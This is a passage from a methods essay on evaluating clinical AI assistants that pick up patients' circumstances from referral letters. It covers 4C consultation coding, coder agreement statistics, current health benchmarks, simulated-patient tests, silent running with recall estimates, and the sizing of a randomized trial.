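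Doctors' own summaries are an unreliable answer key, though using them would save testers effort. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard is strict, because a doctor can reasonably leave facts out of a short note. But an assistant that accurately reported a patient's worry would still lose marks if the doctor had left it out.

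### Coding consultations with the 4C method

Tests on letters cannot show whether a clinician uses what the assistant displays. For that, testers can use content coding for contextualization of care (4C), the method behind Weiner and Schwartz's figures on red flags and adapted plans. The coders need no medical training. Weiner, Ashley and colleagues (2012), in *Content Coding for Contextualization of Care (“4C”) Training and Coding Manual*, set out six steps, shown here with the patient who cannot read the markings on an insulin syringe:

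1. The coder searches the medical record for red flags, such as rising blood sugar, and then listens to the recording of the visit for others.
2. The coder writes down the most direct question the clinician could ask about the red flag, such as "Why is your blood sugar out of control?"
3. The coder listens for whether the clinician asked something close to it.
4. The coder notes whether the patient revealed a contextual factor, either in reply or unprompted.
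5. The coder writes down a plan that would address the factor, such as finding another way to inject the insulin.
6. The coder listens for whether the clinician's plan comes close to that one.

Each visit then falls into one of seven categories. In two, the plan needed no adapting, because there was no red flag or because the clinician asked about it and found no factor behind it. In two others, the clinician adapted the plan to a factor that the patient revealed when asked or volunteered. The remaining three are missed opportunities: the clinician did not ask about the red flag, asked but left the factor out of the plan, or left out a factor that the patient volunteered. The manual tells coders to give clinicians the benefit of the doubt, so the scores may be slightly too high.

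Weiner, Kelly and colleagues (2014), in *Content Coding for Contextualization of Care*, had two coders independently assess 548 red flags:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clinician ask about the red flag? | 88% | 0.76 |
| Did a contextual factor emerge? | 94% | 0.88 |
| Did the plan address it? | 85% | 0.69 |

For the last question, the coders would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. This is good agreement for such a subtle judgement, but when two coders differ on 15% of plans, a three-point difference between two assistants could easily depend on who did the coding. When the coders disagreed, a supervisor listened to the recording, discussed it with the team leader and made the final decision.

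4C measures something that ratings of a doctor's manner can miss. Weiner's group also scored 400 visits by actors on a widely used measure of patient-centred communication. The scores did not correlate with whether the doctor identified the contextual factor and used it in the plan. A doctor who merely expressed sympathy to the man with asthma about his job still received credit for doing so. An assistant could receive the same credit by adding a kind sentence to its summary without using the context in its plan.

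The method needs some changes before it can score a diagnostic assistant:

| What 4C asks about a clinician | What a tester could ask about an assistant |
|---|---|
| Was there a red flag? | Does the record contain one? |
| Did the clinician ask about it? | Did the assistant point it out or suggest a question? |
| Did a factor emerge? | Does any note give the reason? |
| Did the plan address it? | Did the assistant's recommendation fit the reason, and did the clinician's final plan? |

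Testers should not count a red flag as a false alarm just because it had no contextual factor behind it. In the 4,496 recordings Weiner and colleagues analysed, clinicians asked about 3,768 red flags and found a factor for 57% of them. By that count, an assistant that pointed out the same red flags would seem wrong 43% of the time, even though asking was reasonable in every case.

### Whether an LLM could do the coding

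Coding takes up to one and a half times as long as the visit, so automating it would save a lot of work. Researchers have tested LLMs on related tasks, such as rating whether doctors offer patients a choice of treatments and how well they explain the risks. Weiner's group used human coders in its studies, and it is not clear that anyone has validated an LLM for the whole 4C procedure.

The method looks suitable for an LLM because the coder writes down the ideal question and the ideal plan before listening for them, and so checks for specific items rather than searching for whatever is missing. Fox and colleagues did much the same with their lists of facts. The LLM could be tested on John Snow Labs' *Physician Patient Transcripts With 4C Analysis*, which has 405 transcripts of VA primary care visits already coded with 4C. It would be good enough to replace one of two human coders if, at every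 step, it agreed with people about as often as they agree with each other.

The developers of such a coder would have to check that the model's training data did not include the transcripts. They would also have to give it the medical record, because many red flags never come up in conversation. A hospital should not use the same model as both assistant and coder, because a model that misses a hint in a letter may miss it again when it grades the result.

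### What current health benchmarks measure

General health benchmarks, of which OpenAI's HealthBench is the best known, provide only indirect evidence of how an assistant handles patient context. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a response meets. HealthBench gives credit for asking for missing information and for fitting the answer to the user's situation. But it does not present the same conversation with one remark added or removed, so it cannot show whether that remark changed the advice.

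HealthBench is also becoming less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open evaluation project, audited 388 candidate benchmarks and ran eight models on the eight most promising ones. It dropped HealthBench because the scores did not separate the models well enough. Three of the four public benchmarks it kept are from 2026 and relevant here.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 conversations in which a clinician consults the model. Physicians wrote the criteria for each case, and the final score is adjusted for length. The adjustment should discourage an assistant from repeating everything, but it cannot distinguish a concise answer from one that omits the patient's home life. The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* all scored better on patient communication than on clinical decisions. Given the experience with sympathy scores in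 4C research, their higher communication scores are not evidence that they use patient context well.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) comes closer to an assistant's daily work. In each of 100 cases from 21 specialties, a model has to find information in a simulated patient record, take action and document what it did. Software and rubrics check a total of 670 points, and the model succeeds in a case only if it passes every check for that case. This sets a demanding safety standard, but the overall score does not show whether a model failed because it overlooked the patient's circumstances or because it ordered the wrong blood test.

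CHI-Bench covers 75 cases from US health care administration, including 25 in care management, where a patient's circumstances are likely to matter. It, too, gives credit only for complete success. It tests whether a model can follow an operations handbook and finish the paperwork, which is a different skill from noticing that the handbook's usual plan will not work for a particular patient.

Presacan and colleagues' benchmark, Safe-Psych, reveals each psychiatric note one section at a time and records whether the model diagnoses, asks for more information or abstains. This helps test whether an assistant would treat the woman's sleeplessness as an open question, but it doesn't vary the tone of the notes or the patient's circumstances.

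Researchers have also rated how models respond to emotion. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), models were rarely hostile or intrusive but responded less well to emotional cues. One model told a user about alarming possible diagnoses without addressing how the user might feel. Such ratings matter for software that talks to patients, but for an assistant that reports to a clinician, it matters more whether the clinician learns that the patient is frightened.

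A hospital could combine parts of these benchmarks, such as the simulated record from *PhysicianBench* and the physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional. It would still have to write its own paired letters and a test of who sees which information.

### Simulated patients

Once an assistant does well on letters, a hospital can test it in consultations with actors. The script fixes the right answer in advance, so nobody has to guess whether the patient had a problem that never came up. Weiner and Schwartz's four scripts would adapt well, because each already has variants with and without a contextual factor. The hospital could put a matching referral letter in each actor's record and randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the assistant.

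Google DeepMind has tested an AI system on a similar scale. MindStudio's *Harvard and Stanford Physicians Built the Toughest Medical AI Benchmark Yet* describes 20 invented scenarios in which ten doctors played the patients, with scores on 140 aspects of the consultation. Scoring that many aspects can show exactly where a system is weak, but 20 scenarios cannot cover many kinds of home life.

Good results with actors may not carry over to real patients. Weiner describes training that improved doctors' attention to context when they knew someone was observing them. With real patients who carried concealed recorders, the same doctors did no better than untrained colleagues. Clinicians may likewise read an assistant's display carefully during a test but ignore it when they are busy. Unannounced actors reduce this problem, and hospitals should use them if the clinicians have agreed in advance.

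### Silent running on live records

In a silent run, the assistant processes real letters as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output. This exposes it to scanned pages, copied text, missing attachments and old addresses, which invented letters tend to lack. Few studies do anything comparable. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports on a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5% of which used real patient data.

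Real records can also reveal errors that an exam on drugs would miss. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found 178 failures among 148 patients. Only 25 (14%) were factual errors, such as gaps in the model's knowledge of drugs. The study classes the other 153 as failures of contextual reasoning, a broad category that includes overconfidence and misunderstandings of how the health service works. Within that category, 49 failures (28% of the total) came from not adjusting a protocol to the individual patient, which is almost twice the number of factual errors.

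Reviewers in a silent run must check letters in which the assistant found nothing as well as those in which it found something. Suppose it surfaces context from 600 of 4,000 letters. Reviewers read 200 of the 600 and find that 160 contain a relevant factor. They also read 200 of the other 3,400 and find a relevant factor in six:

- Letters with a factor that the assistant found = 600 × 160/200 = 480
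- Letters with a factor that it missed = 3,400 × 6/200 = 102
- Recall = 480 / (480 + 102) = 82%

This estimate is based on only six letters, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. To narrow that range, the reviewers would need to read more of the letters in which the assistant found nothing.

If the assistant also makes predictions, such as whether a patient will miss an appointment, testers should check them during the silent run. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) recommends two checks for a related type of model. One is calibration, meaning that about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the outcome. The other is a search for shortcuts, such as relying on administrative codes instead of the patient's condition. An assistant might learn that patients with a social worker's note miss more appointments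 and then treat the note as a warning about the patient.

Before a silent run, the hospital also has to decide what to do if the assistant finds something urgent, such as a disclosure of violence that the clinic overlooked. Leaving the patient at risk to keep the test silent would be indefensible, so a named clinician should be able to read such findings and act on them.

### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

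The last stage is to test whether patients do better. A study in Kenya shows that researchers can test an assistant in ordinary clinics. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites a report by OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health on 39,849 visits, in which an LLM tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Fewer errors should help patients, but error rates don't directly measure health, and these results cover the whole tool rather than its handling of patient context.

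In the 2022 trial by Weiner and colleagues, coders wrote down in advance what would count as improvement for each red flag. For a patient with two or more emergency visits in the past four months, for example, improvement meant fewer visits afterwards. A new trial should define outcomes the same way but drop the adjustment for the clinician's plan, which made the 2022 outcome result hard to interpret.

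It should also choose patients who could plausibly benefit, since a trial that enrolled everyone would need roughly 9,000 cases in each group. Suppose a chest clinic instead enrols only people who care alone for someone and need a biopsy. If 80% of them normally attend and a prompt about their caring role raises this to 90%, the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives:

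7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² = 196 patients in each group

If one biopsy patient in 20 has a caring role, the clinic would have to screen about 7,800 patients, so several hospitals would probably need to take part. People should do the screening, because otherwise the trial would exclude patients whose caring role the assistant missed. Physicians in both groups would have the GP's letter as usual, but only one group would see the prompt.

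Physicians who see the prompt for some patients may start asking all their patients about caring roles. That would be good for patients but make the prompt look less effective. Randomizing whole clinics avoids this problem but requires more patients. The trial should also count harms, such as delayed biopsies and patients upset by what staff knew. Handler reports that in several studies clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even when they could have detected the error, so the researchers should check what happened whenever the assistant misread a letter.

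By the time such a trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model. The hospital can't repeat the trial for every update, but it can rerun the 200 letters in an afternoon. A new version that does worse on any of the six measures should go back to silent running before clinicians see it. The hospital should keep the letters private and replace some of them each year, because a model trained on them could score well without having improved.
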